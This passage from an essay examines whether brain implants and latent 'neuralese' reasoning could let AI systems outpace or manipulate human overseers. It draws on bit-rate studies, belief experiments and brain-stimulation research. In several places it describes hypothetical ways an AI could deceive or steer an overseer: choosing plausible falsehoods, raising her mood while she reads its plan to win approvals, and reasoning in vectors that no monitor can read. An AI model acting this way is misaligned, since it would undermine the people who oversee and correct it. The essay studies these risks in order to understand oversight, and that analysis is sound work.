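Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", he said. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. Reading an AI's plan is a conscious task, so his objection does not raise the estimate for overseers.

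The limit of 10 bits per second applies to how much a person can understand, and a device could influence them in ways it doesn't cover. An AI that altered someone's balance or mood through an implant would not have to send the change through the person's conscious attention, so they might never get the chance to understand it.

Matt Angle of the implant company Paradromics objects that the figure leaves out most of human experience. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he imagines a fairground game in which a player shoots a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision, but the player also sees the scene, feels the ball and corrects the throw, all of which Angle counts as inner experience. He calculates that even a crude description of posture, with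 14 groups of joints each in one of 10 positions, updated 10 times a second, takes about 465 bits per second.

Angle sells high-capacity implants, but he is right that people want more from their senses than the correct answer to a question. Still, a person can have a rich experience without checking it carefully. The player could enjoy the whole scene and be unable to say afterwards how many people were in the background.

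His other examples are more relevant to oversight. He points out that Hamlet spends a whole soliloquy on a yes-or-no question. A decision on whether to approve an AI's plan also carries one bit at most, yet it may take a week of work. The number of bits in a decision doesn't measure how much thought it needed. Zheng and Meister's method also works best for tasks with a clearly correct answer, such as solving a Rubik's cube, and many of an overseer's judgments have no such answer.

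Jiang notes that all these measurements come from people using natural bodies and ordinary tools, so bypassing both could bring some gain. His doubts about an enormous gain rest partly on a plausible but indirect argument from evolution. Mammals' brains vary in volume by a factor of several thousand, but their electrical rhythms have kept similar frequencies. One proposed explanation is that brains have to keep time with muscles, whose basic proteins are much the same in all mammals. If so, a stream of intentions thousands of times faster than the body would need a kind of timing that brains never evolved.

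People are also limited in how many things they can follow at once. A guest at a noisy party can follow one conversation, but not all the others at the same time. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. A person in charge of a hundred AI systems would have to switch between them, even with a faster connection to each one.

### Approving what leaves the brain

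The same limit applies to what a person sends. *SONIC* describes an experiment in which researchers played rapid sequences of tones to sheep while a Paradromics implant recorded from the part of the brain that processes sound. A neural network identified the tones from the recordings, which yielded more than 200 bits per second, more than human speech carries.

The implant picked up information on its way in from the sheep's ears, not anything the sheep were trying to communicate. If an implant could do the same in a person, it would extract information about 20 times as fast as the person could make choices, at 10 bits per second, so the person could not approve each piece before it left.

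A person could instead approve general rules, such as "never send what I hear". But software would have to apply those rules, as with the safeguards for inner speech, and the person could not watch it closely enough to catch every mistake.

Prediction can reduce the number of approvals a user has to give. Jiang expects real gains from decoders that anticipate the words a user intends. If a device proposes a ten-word sentence, the user can send all ten words with one yes-or-no answer. The user has checked the sentence, even though the device chose most of it. Someone in a hurry might accept "I can support the plan" when they would have said "I can live with the plan".

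### A minute of signal and a month of reading

For incoming information, reading is a useful benchmark, because it is one of the fastest ways to take in ideas. At 250 words a minute, with 5.5 characters a word including spaces and 1 bit per character, a reader takes in

250 × 5.5 × 1 / 60 ≈ 23 bits/s

Suppose a link carries 1 million bits per second, far less than the 200 million that an implant with 1,000 electrodes might record. In one minute, the link delivers 60 million bits. If all of these bits were information of the kind that text carries, a person reading at 23 bits per second would need about 30 days without sleep to read them. At 45 bits per second, the top reading rate in the table, it would take about 15 days.

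Someone who took in 10 bits every second, day and night, for 100 years would acquire about 32 billion bits, which is less than 4 gigabytes. The same link could deliver that in under nine hours.

The argument about constant-factor gains considered a reviewer who was ten times faster. Reading ten times as fast as the benchmark of 23 bits per second would mean taking in 230 bits per second, more than four times the highest rate in the table. A reviewer may save time in other ways, such as finding the right document sooner, but the measurements don't support a tenfold gain in how fast a person can absorb information.

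Speeding up ordinary language also helps less than one might hope. Listeners normally keep up partly by predicting what comes next. *Faster Speech Slows Predictive Processing* (Yin, Sturt and Pickering, 2026) reports three experiments in Mandarin that measured how quickly people responded to the last word of a sentence, for example by naming it or a picture of it. People responded more slowly after faster speech, and the delay was greater when the sentence made the word easy to predict. Faster speech therefore seems to reduce how much context helps listeners.

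### Raw bits and meaning

The 30-day figure holds only if every bit on the link is new information, which is rarely true of real signals. A plain text file typically uses 8 bits per character, but English carries only about 1 bit of information per character. If the link sent plain text, one minute would contain about 1.4 million words, which the person could read in just under four days.

Video strengthens the objection. High-definition video streams at about 5 million bits per second, according to The New York Times. That is five times the rate of the imagined link, yet people can follow a film as it plays. They can also grasp a picture at a glance, even if its file holds many millions of bits. An AI might therefore use images, or something like them, to convey a lot of meaning to a person very quickly.

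But people keep only a little of that information. If recognising an object runs at 30 to 50 bits per second, a half-second glance yields 15 to 25 bits. This is enough to pick one possibility out of at least 30,000, so a viewer can easily tell that a photograph shows a dog on a beach, but can't record the position of every pebble. Zheng and Meister suggest asking dinner guests to close their eyes and describe the room they have just been looking at. People see little sharp detail outside the centre of their gaze, though many feel that they see it everywhere.

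How much a picture helps an overseer therefore depends on whether the problem is in the data it shows. A graph of an AI's spending over a year makes a sudden tenfold jump immediately obvious, but it looks the same if the AI has changed one digit in the account number that receives the money.

Shared knowledge can also let a few bits convey a lot. Jiang points out that a short sentence works because both speakers already share a language, a history and a situation. "Do what we did in March" might stand for a 40-page procedure. An AI that had worked with someone for years could use such references all the time. But the person understands the message only as well as they understood the procedure, and if the AI changed a step in April, they won't learn that from the message.

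An AI could also send only its conclusions. For blind people, Zheng and Meister prefer a computer that names the objects and people in a scene aloud to an implant that tries to transmit the whole image. A similar summary could keep an overseer informed at a comfortable speed, however fast the AI worked. But the overseer would depend on whoever wrote the summary to include the details that mattered, and if the AI wrote it, the overseer would need another way to check it.

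### Believing a statement before rejecting it

A person can understand a statement and still fail to reject it when it is false. René Descartes thought that people first understand an idea and then decide whether to believe it. Baruch Spinoza thought that people believe an idea as soon as they understand it, and that rejecting it takes an extra step. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) realised in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* that interruptions could help tell these theories apart. If Spinoza was right, an interruption should leave people believing false statements but not make them doubt true ones.

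Their first experiment pretended to teach words of the Hopi language to 35 students. It went as follows:

1. A statement such as "A twyrin is a doctor" appeared on a screen for eight seconds. The "Hopi" words were nonsense, so the students could not judge the statements from what they already knew.
2. After a pause, the word "true" or "false" appeared for three seconds. On some trials, neither appeared.
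3. In a third of the trials that counted, a tone sounded three quarters of a second after that word appeared. The student had to press a button as fast as possible.
4. At the end, the students answered questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?" They could also answer that they had received no information about the statement or had never seen it.

| Result | Without interruption | With interruption |
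|---|---|---|
| True statements correctly identified | 55% | 58% |
| False statements correctly identified | 55% | 35% |
| False statements taken for true | 21% | 33% |
| True statements taken for false | 22% | 17% |

The interruption affected only the false statements, as Spinoza's theory predicts. The students did not generally favour "true" when they had no memory to go on, since they mistook 8% of the statements they had never seen for false ones and only 3% for true ones. It is therefore unlikely that they forgot the interrupted statements and guessed "true".

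The experiment was small, with only about 70 answers to interrupted false statements, two from each student. The rise from 21% to 33% was about eight answers, and a difference that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if interruptions had no effect. The drop in correct answers was somewhat stronger evidence.

In a second experiment, Gilbert and colleagues found the same pattern with pictures, even when people learned whether an item was true or false before they saw it. Labels may therefore fail to protect people. A link could mark a suggestion as unreliable, and a person distracted at the wrong moment might still end up believing it.

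In *You can't not believe everything you read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) tested decisions with larger consequences. People read false information about a criminal defendant and then recommended a sentence. According to an essay on Read the Sequences, undistracted readers recommended 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime sound worse and 6.03 years when the statements excused it. Distraction caused readers to believe the false information and use it in sentencing. In another experiment, time pressure had a similar effect on how much people liked a student they had read about.

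### Plausible and implausible falsehoods

Unlike most real claims, a statement about twyrins sounds neither likely nor unlikely. In *Plausibility matters*, Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) repeated the Hopi experiment with statements that differed in plausibility. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. The bias towards "true" did not hold for implausible statements, which people instead seemed to treat as false from the start. An earlier summary, *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions* (2019), reports that when statements were plausible, people mistook false ones for true more often than the reverse.

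This result counts against the theory that people believe everything they understand. It fits better with epistemic vigilance, which Dan Sperber and colleagues described in 2010. They argued that people have mental mechanisms to protect them from misinformation, because listening to others would otherwise be too risky. Listeners consider whether the speaker is competent and honest, and whether the claim fits what they already know. Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, has since argued that people are much less gullible than many psychologists assume.

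Thought-level communication could weaken both kinds of check. A person can judge a speaker only if they know someone else is speaking, and under Musk's plan the AI's contributions would feel like the person's own ideas. Comparing a claim with what they already know takes relevant knowledge and time to use it. Someone overseeing an AI in an unfamiliar field may not know which claims are implausible.

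Vigilance works best against clumsy falsehoods, but AI systems often make mistakes that sound reasonable. The typing decoder, for example, turned a sentence about cars into a well-formed English sentence about falling down the stairs. A deceptive AI could deliberately choose a falsehood that matched a person's expectations.

### What this means for people who check AI output

These experiments on belief did not involve AI output, and an overseer's work is easier in some ways and harder in others. The students in the Hopi experiment had no reason to expect deception and could not reread the statements, whereas a professional reviewer expects errors, can reread a document and can test it with other software. But the students only had to remember whether the screen had shown "true" or "false", while a reviewer usually has to work out the answer and may have hundreds of items waiting.

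Pressing a button once, less than a second after learning that a statement was false, was enough to disrupt the students. A fast link could have the same effect, because the next message would arrive while the person was still thinking about the last one. If the experiments are a good guide, the person would be most likely to keep believing the plausible errors.

A designer could make the link hold each new message until the person had accepted or rejected the previous one. The person could also mark an item as uncertain and return to it later instead of guessing. This would protect their ability to filter, but the link would run only as fast as they could judge the messages.

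### The measured and unmeasured parts of premise 3

The speed claim in premise 3 is well supported for ordinary ways of taking in information. No rate in Zheng and Meister's table is above 50 bits per second. The only higher figure they discuss comes from a report of a woman who seemed to memorise random dots at 100 bits per second, which they doubt because no later study supported it. Even if the report were correct, a link at 1 million bits per second would be 10,000 times faster than she was. BCIs don't have to run at such speeds, since designers can slow a link down or send summaries.

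Applying this limit to a brain implant is an extrapolation. The people in these studies used their eyes, ears and hands, and no measurement rules out the possibility that direct stimulation could deliver ideas faster. But the limit seems to lie in central thinking rather than the senses, so a large improvement is unlikely. The claim that people would check a fast stream of ideas badly is a larger extrapolation, because it relies on small experiments with simple statements and on a bias that disappears when a claim sounds implausible.

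There is even less evidence about the foreign form of the exchange. Unfamiliar material does slow people down. Expert typists become much slower when they have to copy random letters, and the world record for memorising binary digits is 4.9 bits per second, far below the rate for reading English. Memory champions typically turn the items into images and place them along a familiar route in their minds, in effect translating foreign material into something they already understand.

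But these champions knew what a 0 and a 1 were. An AI model's internal states contain thousands of bits at each step, and a person who received them directly might not know what any of the bits meant.

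## Experiments that put signals into the brain

No existing device sends anything like an AI model's internal states into a brain. The devices tried so far deliver pulses of current, which usually produce a flash of light, a sensation of touch or a twitch. Premise 2, that an AI could put thought-like content into a person, goes far beyond these effects.

### How a pulse of current becomes an experience

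An electrode in the brain produces a sensation in four steps:

1. A short pulse of current spreads from the electrode into the surrounding tissue.
2. The current changes the voltage across the membranes of nearby nerve cells, and some of them fire.
3. These cells pass signals on to the neurons they normally connect to.
4. The rest of the brain responds much as it would if the signals had come from the eyes or the skin.

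An electrical pulse to the visual cortex makes a person see a spot of light called a phosphene. The same pulse may feel like a tap on the finger if it goes to the part of the cortex that handles touch, or make the finger twitch if it goes to the motor cortex. The pulse itself has no meaning, and its effect depends on where it arrives. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) does something similar without surgery, using a coil held against the head to produce a brief magnetic pulse that causes a current in the cortex underneath.

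Vision and touch are relatively easy to stimulate because the brain lays them out like maps. Neighbouring points in the visual cortex correspond to neighbouring points in the field of view. A researcher with 100 electrodes there can switch them on one at a time, ask the person where they saw light, and have a rough map after 100 tests.

Nobody has a map like this for concepts. Word meanings are spread over much of the cortex, and an electrode activates a cluster of neurons that may have unrelated functions. If a concept depended on the exact combination of active sites, 100 electrodes that are each on or off would give 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations. Testing one per second would take far longer than the age of the universe. The search would be much shorter if the brain's format were regular, like binary notation in Dennett's example of the light bulbs. But someone would still have to use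 the person's descriptions of their experiences to work out what each part of the code stood for.

Stimulation can sometimes produce more than a flash of light. In the mid-twentieth century, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the temporal lobes of awake patients with epilepsy, and a few heard music or seemed to relive a scene. But Penfield could not choose the scene, and the content came from the patient's own brain. To communicate a particular idea, an AI would need to control the content.

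### Reading with an implant in the eye

The best results in artificial vision come from stimulating the retina rather than the brain. PRIMA is a chip 2 millimetres square for people with geographic atrophy, an advanced form of macular degeneration that destroys the light-sensitive cells in the centre of the retina. A camera on the patient's glasses films the scene, and the glasses project a processed version onto the chip as near-infrared light. The chip's 378 pixels turn this light into current, which stimulates the retina's surviving cells. The signals then travel along the optic nerve as usual.

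In a trial published in October 2025, surgeons implanted PRIMA in 38 people. After a year, 26 of the 32 people assessed (81%) had improved by at least 0.2 logMAR (two lines on a standard eye chart), according to NZ Optics. Moorfields Eye Hospital's *Pioneering eye device restores reading vision to blind eyes* reports that 84% could read letters, numbers and words using the device.

These are large gains for people who had lost their central vision, but practice and motivation may explain part of the improvement. The trial was open-label, so everyone knew they had the implant, and baseline-controlled, so the researchers compared each person with their own earlier results rather than with a separate group (HealthDay, 2025). Science Corporation, which is developing PRIMA, funded the study (Retinal Physician).

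A PRIMA user who reads "bread" on a packet receives a concept through an implant, but only in the way that anyone receives a concept by reading a label. The chip supplies a pattern of light, and the person recognises the letters and understands the word. An AI could send text through such a device, and the user could doubt it just as they could doubt text on a screen. They could also take it in only as fast as they can read.

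### Artificial sight through the visual cortex

Cortical implants are much less advanced, but they bypass the eye and the optic nerve, so they could help people who have lost both. In a study published in 2021, Eduardo Fernández and colleagues placed 96 electrodes in the visual cortex of a woman who had been completely blind for years. During the six months she had the implant, she could identify some letters and the boundaries of some objects from patterns of phosphenes.

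Neuralink's planned implant, Blindsight, would also send images from a camera in a pair of glasses to the visual cortex. Neuralink had not reported implanting it in anyone by November 2026, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk confirma que “pronto” llegará el chip cerebral de Neuralink* (2026). In monkeys, stimulation caused eye movements consistent with seeing a spot of light, but monkeys cannot describe what they see. Musk has compared the first users' likely vision to Atari graphics and suggested that later versions could exceed natural sight and add infrared or radar.

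Adding electrodes may not achieve this. Ta Nea's *Νέο «θαύμα» από τον Μασκ και την Neuralink* (2026) reports that University of Washington researchers doubted in 2024 that cortical implants could provide sharp vision, because stimulating an electrode does not produce anything like a pixel. Neurons in the visual cortex respond to features such as edges at particular angles, and a single electrode activates many neurons that respond to different features. If engineers cannot yet reproduce the brain's code for a simple edge, which scientists have studied for decades, they are a long way from reproducing its code for an argument.

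### Touch on a paralysed hand

Stimulation for touch has been studied in people for longer. Technology Networks' *Brain Stimulation Restored Touch Sensations Safely Over 10 Years* describes five volunteers with spinal cord injuries who received a total of 168 million pulses over a combined 27 years, with no serious adverse events. The sensations stayed on the hand. They continued after the current stopped in only about one of every 23,000 trials, usually for less than ten seconds. On average, 64% of the electrodes still worked.

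The sensations have also become more varied. Volunteers in another experiment felt edges, curves and movement across the hand, according to Popular Science's *Brain-connected implants help paralyzed patients feel objects and shapes*. In a 2025 study, three men with paralysed hands adjusted the stimulation until it matched an object shown on a tablet. ScienceBlog's *Brain Implant Creates Realistic Touch Sensations in Paralyzed Hands* reports that one described a cat's warm, silky fur and another an apple's smooth, cool surface.

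The idea of a cat came from the picture, not the electrodes. When the men later had no picture, they could still match the sensations to the objects better than chance, so the stimulation did carry some information. But the settings they had chosen for different objects overlapped a great deal. Their expectations probably turned a vague sensation into the feeling of fur, much as a language model turns a weak brain signal into a fluent sentence.

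Some newer systems combine reading and writing. One of the most complete two-way links in a person so far is the "double neural bypass" that Nature Asia describes. It reads a 42-year-old paralysed man's intention to move, then stimulates his spinal cord to help move his hand and stimulates his cortex to provide touch. Surgeons placed two electrode arrays in his motor cortex and three in the area for touch, according to National Geographic.

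### From one brain to another

Brain-to-brain experiments come closer, at least in name, to sending thoughts. In *Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies*, Grau, Ginhoux and colleagues (2014) sent the words "hola" and "ciao" in binary from a person in India to two people in France. The sender imagined moving their hands for a 1 and their feet for a 0, and an EEG cap detected the difference. A computer emailed each bit to Strasbourg, where a robot held a TMS coil to the receiver's head. The robot angled the coil so that the receiver saw a flash for a 1 and none for a 0. The receiver then said aloud whether they had seen a flash.

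Each word took 20 bits, at 5 bits per letter. Grau and colleagues sent every bit seven times and took the majority result, or 140 bits in all. The link carried 2 bits per minute, so one word took 70 minutes. The overall error rate was 11% for one word and 4% for the other. If errors are independent, a single copy of the word with the 11% error rate had about a 10% chance of arriving intact (0.89²⁰). With seven copies, the chance was about 92%.

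The receivers could not have recognised either word from the flashes, because the researchers had scrambled the order of the bits. Unscrambling the bits and counting the votes afterwards produced the words. The experiment did show that information can get from one brain to another without passing through the receiver's eyes, ears or skin. In an earlier version, the coil moved to a different spot for a 0, and the receiver might have felt or heard the difference, so the researchers switched to rotating the coil in one place and gave the receivers earplugs and eye masks.

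*A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* (Rao, Stocco and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which signals from one person's brain triggered movements of another person's hand. The sender could see a computer game but had no controls, while the receiver, about a mile away, had a touchpad but could not see the game. When the sender imagined moving their right hand to fire at a rocket, a pulse from a TMS coil made the receiver's hand jerk and press the touchpad. The three pairs destroyed 83%, 25% and 38% of the rockets. In control rounds, with the coil turned so that it couldn't move the hand, they destroyed none. Most failures came from errors in reading the sender's brain signals, since the receivers' hands responded to nearly every pulse.

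In *Playing 20 Questions with the Mind*, Stocco, Prat and colleagues (2015) had one person guess which of eight objects another had been given. The guesser selected three yes-or-no questions, and a flash meant yes. If the answers showed that the object couldn't fly, was a mammal and was a pet, it was a dog. The link carried three bits, and the guesser got the idea of a dog from the list on the screen.

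*BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2019) connected three people. Two senders told a receiver whether to rotate a block in a game like Tetris. The receiver could not see where the block would land, and answered through their own EEG cap. Five groups made the right move in 81% of trials on average, compared with 50% by chance.

| Experiment | What the receiver experienced | Information transmitted |
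|---|---|---|
| Grau and colleagues | A flash or no flash | 2 bits per minute, including repeats |
| Rao and colleagues | A jerk of the hand | 4 to 13 bits per round, at no more than 3 bits per minute |
| Stocco and colleagues | A flash or no flash | At most 3 bits per game |
| *BrainNet* | A flash or no flash from each sender | 0.34 bits per decision from the more reliable sender |

Speech carries about 39 bits per second, more than the link to Strasbourg carried in a quarter of an hour. Safety rules account for part of the gap, since Rao and colleagues waited at least 20 seconds between pulses. But even with a thousand times as many flashes, the receiver would still see only flashes, and the two people would still need to agree on a code.

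Progress since 2019 has mostly been in other directions. *High‐Precision, Low‐Threshold Neuromodulation With Ultraflexible Electrode Arrays for Brain‐to‐Brain Interfaces* describes a person steering two mice with eight different commands, or three bits per command. Bentley (2026), in *Can your brain talk to others while asleep?*, notes that researchers can roughly decode imagined scenes but have no way to transfer them into another brain. *Mine or Yours?*, a paper on communication between AI models, states that human brain-to-brain links have so far passed only simple, mostly binary signals.

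Experiments on rats have gone somewhat further. According to *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation*, researchers recorded activity from the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, while trained rats did a short-term memory task. When the researchers sent this activity to the brains of untrained rats, those rats did better at the task. This suggests that stimulation can transfer something useful for memory. The improvement doesn't show that the untrained rats received the trained rats' memories, and nobody knows what the untrained rats experienced.

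### Whose movement it was

A person who sees an odd flash while a robot holds a coil to their head knows where the flash came from. It is less clear whether people would recognise an outside influence on their own actions. Penfield often made patients' hands move by stimulating the motor cortex, and when he asked them about it, they said that he had caused the movement and they had not. Stocco and colleagues point out that Rao's receivers had a similar experience, because their hands moved without their feeling any desire to move them.

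Stimulation elsewhere can produce the desire to move or speak. *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (2009), by Michel Desmurget and colleagues, describes stimulating the brains of seven patients during awake surgery. Weak current in the parietal cortex gave patients a strong wish to move a hand, arm or foot, or to speak. With stronger current, they believed they had actually moved, although sensors on their muscles detected no activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, made patients move, but they firmly denied having moved.

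| Area stimulated | Did the body move? | What the patient reported |
|---|---|---|
| Motor cortex (Penfield) | Yes | The surgeon had caused the movement |
| Parietal cortex, weak current | No | A wish to move |
| Parietal cortex, stronger current | No | Having moved |
| Premotor cortex | Yes | Not having moved |

The parietal results are the closest that stimulation has come to inserting a thought. They show that a current can create the experience of wanting to do something, and that people can be wrong about whether they have acted. But the experiment involved only a few patients in an operating theatre, all of whom knew that surgeons were stimulating their brains. It did not test whether people unaware of the stimulation would have taken the wish for their own. The patients also wished only to move parts of their bodies, which is very different from wanting to approve a particular plan.

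Andrea Serino and colleagues studied the sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's own actions, in a paralysed man with an implant in his motor cortex. In *Sense of agency for intracortical brain–machine interfaces* (2022), they decoded the movement he intended and gave him feedback that only sometimes matched it. He felt more strongly that he had caused the movement when the feedback matched. Activity in his motor cortex also reflected both the mismatches and his sense of control.

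The experiment involved only one person, and the researchers changed the feedback, not his intentions. Still, the result suggests that people partly judge authorship by comparing what happened with what they meant to do. If so, this judgement gives them little protection against a device that can read their intentions. If an AI knew that a person wanted to send a polite refusal, it could choose the wording, and the email would probably feel like the person's own because it matched the intention. A match may not always be enough, though. Nancy Smith, whose imagined piano seemed to play itself, noticed something strange even though the notes were the ones she wanted.

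### Changes in mood and personality

Mood raises a different problem, because people seldom know exactly why they feel as they do. In *Electric current stimulates laughter*, a short 1998 report, Itzhak Fried and colleagues described a 16-year-old girl whose brain they stimulated while looking for the source of her epilepsy. Current at one spot in the left frontal lobe made her laugh and feel amused. Each time, she attributed her laughter to something different around her, such as a picture or the doctors in the room, whom she said she found funny. She did not report that the laughter felt strange or came from outside her.

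This is only one patient, but her mistake is common. Someone who is irritable because they slept badly may blame a colleague for their mood. If an AI could make an overseer slightly more cheerful while she read its plan, she might conclude that the plan was good.

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) provides evidence of how signals put into the brain affect people in everyday life. Surgeons place thin electrodes deep in the brain, and a pulse generator under the skin supplies the current. Doctors use it mainly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. *A distressed mind in a repaired body?*, a 2006 study by Michael Schüpbach and colleagues, followed 29 people with Parkinson's who had the operation. Their movement improved a great deal, but 19 said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves afterwards, and one said they felt like a robot.

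Other researchers doubt that DBS often changes personality. In *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, the philosopher Frederic Gilbert and two co-authors reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found that a large ethical debate rested on very few first-hand studies. They concluded that writers had repeated the hypothesis until it looked like a fact.

Schüpbach's interviews don't settle whether the current directly alters personality, because other changes could also make patients feel unlike themselves. Parkinson's disease itself affects mood, and doctors usually reduce a patient's medication after the operation. A person who can suddenly walk and work again may also find that their marriage and daily life no longer suit them.

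The dispute over how common these changes are leaves open how many go unnoticed. Interviews can record a change the patient has noticed, as when one says "I don't recognise myself", but a patient who had become less cautious without realising it would tell the interviewer that nothing had happened. A better test would vary the stimulation without telling the patient or a relative, then compare their accounts. The relative might detect changes more reliably than the patient.

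### Stimulators that adjust themselves

Ordinary deep brain stimulation (DBS) delivers the same pulses all day. Adaptive stimulators for Parkinson's adjust the pulses to a brain rhythm, which can reduce side effects. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes systems that learn a separate rule for each patient and make each decision in under 10 milliseconds. Nobody could approve each decision at that speed, so the patient and doctor can only set limits in advance and judge the results afterward.

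A stimulator that learns may also drift from the behaviour that doctors tested, as the essay points out, or misread the brain signal and destabilise the patient's mood. Neither fault requires an AI with goals of its own. If the change were slow enough, the patient might adapt to each step and never notice the overall change.

The essay goes too far when it claims that no practical obstacles separate stabilising a depressed patient's mood from "nudging" people. A device for Parkinson's can target a measurable brain rhythm, but nobody has identified a comparable signal for an intention to vote against the inspection. Steering someone towards a particular decision would require a way to measure progress towards it and a site in the brain where applying current would move them towards it.

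But the essay's warning is reasonable for broad states such as mood, energy or unease. An AI that could both read and stimulate the brain could change these without understanding its code. It could try a small adjustment, see whether the person became calmer, and keep whatever worked. Adaptive stimulators already work this way, with a doctor choosing the target. If the target were the person's willingness to agree, the AI could measure success by counting approvals.

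### Whether people can tell

People can usually attribute an inserted signal, such as a phosphene or a sudden jerk of the hand, to a device when it looks or feels unlike anything the body normally produces. Receivers in *BrainNet* also learned which of two senders to trust when the software made one of them give wrong answers in 10 of 16 trials. They could do this because each sender's answer arrived separately and they saw whether each move had worked. Someone who receives an unlabelled idea, with no quick way to check it, lacks both kinds of information.

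People are less reliable at recognising inserted wishes and moods as foreign. Desmurget's patients felt a desire that the current had created, and Fried's patient attributed her amusement to the people around her. These experiments don't show that people would always be fooled, but they make it unsafe to assume that an inserted state will feel foreign. *Mine or Yours?* cites a 2008 proposal by the philosopher William Hirstein to connect one person's perceptions to another's frontal lobes. Hirstein expected the receiver to recognise that the content was not their own, but no one has tried this with people.

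Researchers have almost nothing to test when it comes to beliefs and abstract ideas. The closest work in people is on memory. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues reported that patients with epilepsy remembered more when electrodes stimulated the hippocampus with patterns based on the patients' own successful attempts. The stimulation strengthened what the patients were already learning and did not add new facts. After decades of stimulating patients' brains, Penfield wrote that he had found no place in the cortex where current would make a patient believe or decide something.

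Premise 2 is therefore true for simple sensations, movements and some moods. It has a little support for intentions to move and none yet for specific ideas. An AI with today's tools could not make a minister think of postponing an inspection, but if it had electrodes in the right place, it might make her feel less worried when somebody else suggested it.

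## Experiments on AI models that reason and communicate without words

Under premise 4, no monitor could read a thought-level exchange, even with a full copy of the signals. Existing implants don't carry ideas, so nobody can test this on a link between a person and an AI. The nearest test is on AI models that reason in internal vectors instead of words, or pass such vectors to each other.

The comparison is good in one important respect, because researchers who study a model have a full copy of it. They can store every number, run the model again on the same input, change one value to see the effect, and collect millions of examples overnight.

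Nobody can do this with a living brain. An implant records from a tiny share of the neurons, and the brain never returns to exactly the same state. Language models learn mostly from human text, so their internal states may be closer to words than a person's wordless reactions. If researchers could not read wordless reasoning even in a model, a monitor would probably fail with a brain–AI link too. Success with models would show only that a monitor could read the AI's half of the exchange.

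### Reasoning with and without words

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It normally writes in a cycle:

1. The model turns each token of the text so far into a vector.
2. The vectors pass through a series of blocks. Each block transforms them and adds information from earlier tokens.
3. The model uses the final vector to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program picks one.
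4. The chosen token joins the text, and the cycle starts again.

A reasoning model uses this cycle to write a chain of thought before it answers. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives the example of finding two numbers with a sum of 10 and a product of 21. The model first tries 5 and 5, calculates that their product is 25, and then tries 3 and 7. Anyone who reads the chain of thought can see the failed first attempt.

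In latent reasoning, the model skips step 3 and feeds the final vector back in as if it were the vector of the next token. It may repeat this many times before it writes anything. Some people call the result "neuralese".

Step 3 helps a monitor because it forces a model to write down intermediate results. Korbak (2025) explains in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* that transformers, the design behind most language models, have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks. Suppose a model has 50 blocks, each block can do one step of a calculation, and a problem takes 400 sequential steps. The model needs eight passes through its blocks. Between passes, it can carry the latest result forward only by writing a token, whereas a latent-reasoning model could make all eight passes without writing any text.

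### How much a vector can hold

If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each choice of a token carries at most

log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits

A vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, holds

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

One vector has roughly the capacity of 4,000 written tokens, or about 3,000 words, which would take a person 12 minutes to read.

However, a message can carry less information than its capacity allows. English text uses only part of its capacity, at about 1 bit per character. Vectors also use only part of theirs, since many slightly different vectors lead a model to the same output. If researchers could round each number from 16 bits to 4 without changing any of the model's answers, at least three quarters of the capacity would have had no effect on those answers. The remaining 16,384 bits might still be largely redundant.

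The figure of 4,000 is therefore a ratio of capacities, and it doesn't mean that a model reasons 4,000 times more per step without words. But it shows why a monitor can't guess what the numbers mean just by looking at them.

### Latent reasoning since 2024

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced an early and influential version, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. They found that a single vector could represent several possible next steps at once. For example, a traveller might be able to reach a town through either B or C. A model that writes "go to B" has committed to B and must backtrack if that road is closed. If the vector (1, 0) stands for B and (0, 1) for C, a model could instead continue with (0.6, 0.4), which keeps both routes open and leans towards B.

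Coconut did better than written reasoning on certain logic tasks that need a lot of search. It also offered a better balance between accuracy and computation. These gains don't show that it would reason better in general.

Latent reasoning is harder to train than reasoning in text. A written worked example exists in advance, so the model can learn from all its tokens at once. With latent reasoning, the model has to calculate each step before it can start the next, and there is no correct vector to compare each step with. A later method, CODI, gets around this second problem with a teacher model that reasons in words. The student model learns to produce the right answer and to match the teacher's internal states at particular steps. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines both methods in models with up to 4 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

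Another approach keeps the written chain of thought but lets the model do more silent work before each token. A "looped" transformer sends its vectors through the same blocks several times. Three of the models that Raschka describes differ greatly in how far they take this:

| Model | Separate blocks | Rounds | Block steps per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |
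| Recurrent-depth model (2025) | 8, of which 4 repeat | Up to 64 | Up to 260 |

Extra rounds help with some tasks more than others. On a test of common sense, the recurrent-depth model stopped improving after about eight rounds, but it kept improving with more rounds on mathematics and programming. In a separate study, looping made a model better at multi-step mathematics but did not increase the number of facts it could store.

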